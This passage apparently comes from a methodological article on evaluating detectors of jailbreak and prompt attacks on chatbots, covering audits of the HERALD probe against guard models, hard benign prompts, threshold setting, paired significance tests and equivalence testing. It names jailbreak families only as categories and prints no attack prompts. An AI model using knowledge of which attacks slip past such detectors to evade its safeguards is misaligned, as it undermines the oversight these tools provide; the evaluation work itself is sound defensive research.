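| Embedding classifier on Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 75.9 | −3.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | −1.6 |

The audit so far supports the paper. The embedding classifier on OLMo2-7B fell only from 94.2 to 90.1, so close copies of training prompts explain little of its success. HERALD's lead over it grew from 4.2 points to 5.6.

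On the dissimilar prompts, HERALD leads ShieldGemma 2 by 1.5 points and Llama Guard 3 by 0.9, according to Mohammad and Bayazıt's own figures, although they write that it keeps a lead of about 2.5 to 3 points over the guard models. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 was 2.0 points on the full set, so restricting the test to dissimilar prompts cut that lead by more than half.

On Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD trails both guard models on both sets of prompts. On WildJailbreak, it beats all four guard models the paper tested only when it runs on OLMo2-7B. On the other three language models, it trails ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 3, although the paper claims that it beats all four guard models on every language model.

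The audit has gaps too. The paper doesn't report what share of the 412 prompts were attacks, and that share affects F1. The overlap cutoff was the tenth percentile, so the 412 prompts came from a pool of at least 4,120. The WildJailbreak set that Fomin used has only 2,210, so the audit may have drawn on prompts outside the main test. Prompts that share few word pairs can also still be paraphrases. Still, the audit revealed how much of the lead over Llama Guard 3 depended on familiar prompts.

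### Include harmless prompts that look dangerous

An average over easy benign datasets can hide a detector's errors on the one that most resembles a chatbot's traffic. HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B let through an average of 98.8% of prompts across seven benign datasets. Most of these datasets contain exam questions, mathematics or code, which few detectors would mistake for an attack. HERALD wrongly flagged none of the mathematics problems but 5.3% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca.

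A test needs ordinary prompts from real users to estimate the everyday false alarm rate, and harmless prompts that look harmful to show what triggers the detector. The second kind should come from more than one source, because in Shire and Kim's work, extra training fixed false alarms only on prompts written for their benchmark.

The scores on hard benign prompts show whether raising the threshold would help. In one of Shire and Kim's runs, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of these prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so a moderate increase in the threshold would not let them through.

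### Set thresholds on validation data and match false positives

Default thresholds can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, two detectors judge 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign prompts.

| Detector (invented) | Recall at default threshold | False positive rate at default threshold | Recall at 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 6% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 0.5% | 76% |

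At the default thresholds, A looks better by 15 points, but it flags 600 benign prompts while B flags only 50. Raising A's threshold until it flags 100 benign prompts removes 500 false alarms, but A also stops catching 300 attacks with similar scores. Lowering B's threshold until it also flags 100 benign prompts lets it catch 60 more attacks, which puts B ahead by 21 points.

Suppose B catches 82% of attacks when it flags 6% of benign prompts. A is then better for an operator who can tolerate that many false alarms, and B is better for one who can't. A paper should therefore compare recall at several false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

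In Fomin's study, the probe caught more jailbreaks than Prompt Guard 2 at default thresholds but fewer than half as many when both were set to the same false positive rate.

Thresholds should come from validation data, because choosing them on the test prompts makes a detector look better than it would in use. But detectors with the same false positive rate on validation data may have different rates on the test data. For example, two detectors that each flag 1% of benign validation prompts may flag 4% and 2% of benign prompts from a new source.

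The solution is to report two results. The first is the recall and false positive rate on the test data at thresholds fixed on validation data, which is what an operator would experience. The second is recall at equal false positive rates on the test data, which only shows which detector ranks prompts better.

Fixed thresholds can also be unstable. Across the five DeBERTa runs, the threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 on familiar data barely changed, because almost any threshold worked there. Choosing a threshold for a target false positive rate requires enough benign validation prompts, since with only 100, a single error gives a 1% rate.

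### Report each family, with its cost

An evaluation should report results for each attack family, not only an average, so that operators can see which attacks get through. It should also give the number of prompts and distinct templates in each family, since results on forty copies of one template are weak evidence of performance on another.

How much computation a detector adds depends on which model the operator already runs. HERALD stores only 262 kilobytes and adds almost no computation if the chatbot it protects is also the model whose activations it uses. It beats every guard model when it uses OLMo2-7B, but someone who runs a Llama chatbot would have to run OLMo2-7B as well to get those results. Using HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B avoids running a second model, but its average F1 is then 86.3, lower than Llama Guard 3's 87.8.

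### Sampling error and paired tests

Suppose a detector has recall $r$ on $n$ independent attacks. The standard error, which indicates how much that recall would typically vary from one sample of attacks to another, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

On the 376 unfamiliar attacks used by Zizzo and colleagues, DeBERTa had a recall of 0.91 and Granite Guardian 0.944. Their standard errors are about 0.015 and 0.012. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

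$$\sqrt{0.015^2+0.012^2}\approx0.019,$$

so the gap of 0.034 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.003 to 0.071. That includes no difference at all, and also a 7-point advantage for Granite Guardian.

But the results are not independent, because both detectors judged the same attacks. A paired test uses this. Attacks that both detectors caught, or both missed, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of attacks that only Granite Guardian caught and $c$ the number that only DeBERTa caught. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. For $b>c$, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

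$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

Granite Guardian caught 13 more attacks, so $b-c=13$. The published recalls don't reveal $b$ and $c$ themselves, and the answer depends on them.

| Caught only by Granite Guardian | Caught only by DeBERTa | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 23 | 10 | 0.035 |
| 34 | 21 | 0.10 |

The first row applies if Granite Guardian caught every attack that DeBERTa caught, and the last applies if they missed no attacks in common. The same 13-attack gap could therefore be strong evidence or hardly any. Publishing each detector's verdict on each prompt would show which row applies. But Granite Guardian also flagged more benign prompts, so the detectors should be compared at matched false positive rates to determine which is better.

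McNemar's test can compare two detectors' recall but not their F1, for which researchers can use a paired bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference in F1 between the two detectors on it. They repeat this thousands of times to see how widely the difference varies. If many prompts share a template, they should draw templates at random and include all the prompts from each, or the result will look too certain.

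Mohammad and Bayazıt used a paired bootstrap and described any F1 improvement of at least 0.5 points as statistically significant. That threshold is unlikely to hold for the 412 dissimilar prompts. If HERALD's 0.9-point lead over Llama Guard 3 on these prompts were in accuracy, it would amount to about four prompts, and McNemar's test would give a $p$-value of at least 0.125.

Results for a single attack family are often even less certain. The ChatGPT DAN set in the IBM benchmark has only 18 prompts, so each one changes recall by 5.6 points. Even a detector that caught all 18 could plausibly have a true recall of 85%. A reasonable minimum for a claim about one family is 100 independent prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points when recall is near 90%.

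### Failing to beat a baseline is not equivalence

A gap that isn't statistically significant does not show that two detectors are equally good, because a small enough test would fail to distinguish almost any two detectors. In the unpaired calculation above, the data are consistent with no difference, but also with DeBERTa's detection rate being 7 points lower.

To show equivalence, researchers must choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter in practice, say 3 points of recall. They can then claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3 points. The interval is 90% because the usual 5% error rate applies at each end. DeBERTa and Granite Guardian fail this test because the measured gap between them, 3.4 points, is already outside that range.

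Showing equivalence takes a larger test set than most studies have. If two detectors both had a true recall of 0.92 and made independent errors, researchers would need about 1,400 attacks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points. They would need fewer if the detectors tended to miss the same attacks. For a simple baseline, it may be enough to show that it is not worse by more than the chosen margin, since there is no need to rule out that it is better.

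The size of the margin should depend on how the detector will be used. Losing three points of recall may be acceptable in a customer-service chatbot if the detector needs a fraction of the memory, but unacceptable in a system that screens for help with biological weapons. The false positive rate needs its own margin, and even when two detectors are equivalent on average, one can miss an entire attack family that the other catches.

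### Objections to the procedure

Holding out one dataset at a time can take a lot of compute. With 17 datasets, it means training 17 classifiers, or $17\times16=272$ if a second dataset is set aside for tuning in every possible combination. Fomin reports that each round takes minutes for a logistic regression but could be prohibitive for compute-intensive fine-tuning. Researchers can instead divide the datasets into five groups and hold out one group at a time. They can also run the full procedure on the simple baselines and a reduced one on the large model, provided that every direct comparison uses the same splits. Word-count classifiers train on an ordinary processor, so compute is no reason to skip the full procedure for them.

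Commercial guardrails are harder to compare with a baseline because their developers rarely release training code or data. Outsiders therefore cannot retrain them to separate the effect of the design from that of the data. They can instead fine-tune an open model of similar size on the shared data as a stand-in, and test the product itself on prompts written after its release. The stand-in helps account for model size, and the newer prompts reduce the chance that the product was trained on the test. Neither method shows how the product would perform if it had been trained on the shared data.

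People also disagree about how to sort attacks into families. Two graduate annotators sorted 150 of Shire and Kim's attacks into six types using written definitions, and disagreed on about one in five. Some disagreement is unavoidable because one prompt can use both role-play and encoding. Researchers can remove a prompt from training if any annotator assigns it to the held-out family, publish the labels, and repeat the test with a second taxonomy to report whether the ranking of detectors changes.

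Finally, researchers may overfit a fixed public protocol even if nobody trains on the test data. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector that all have a true recall of 0.91, tests each on 376 attacks and publishes the best. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 2.8 points too high on average, by luck alone. Similar versions make similar errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it could still exceed many reported gains.

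Shire and Kim froze their test sets and published checksums, so anyone can verify that a later study used the same prompts. This makes results reproducible, but it doesn't stop researchers from repeatedly tuning on those prompts. A benchmark's maintainers could keep the frozen set for comparison with older work and add a private set matched to it in severity and style. They could replace the private set regularly and limit how often each team can test on it.
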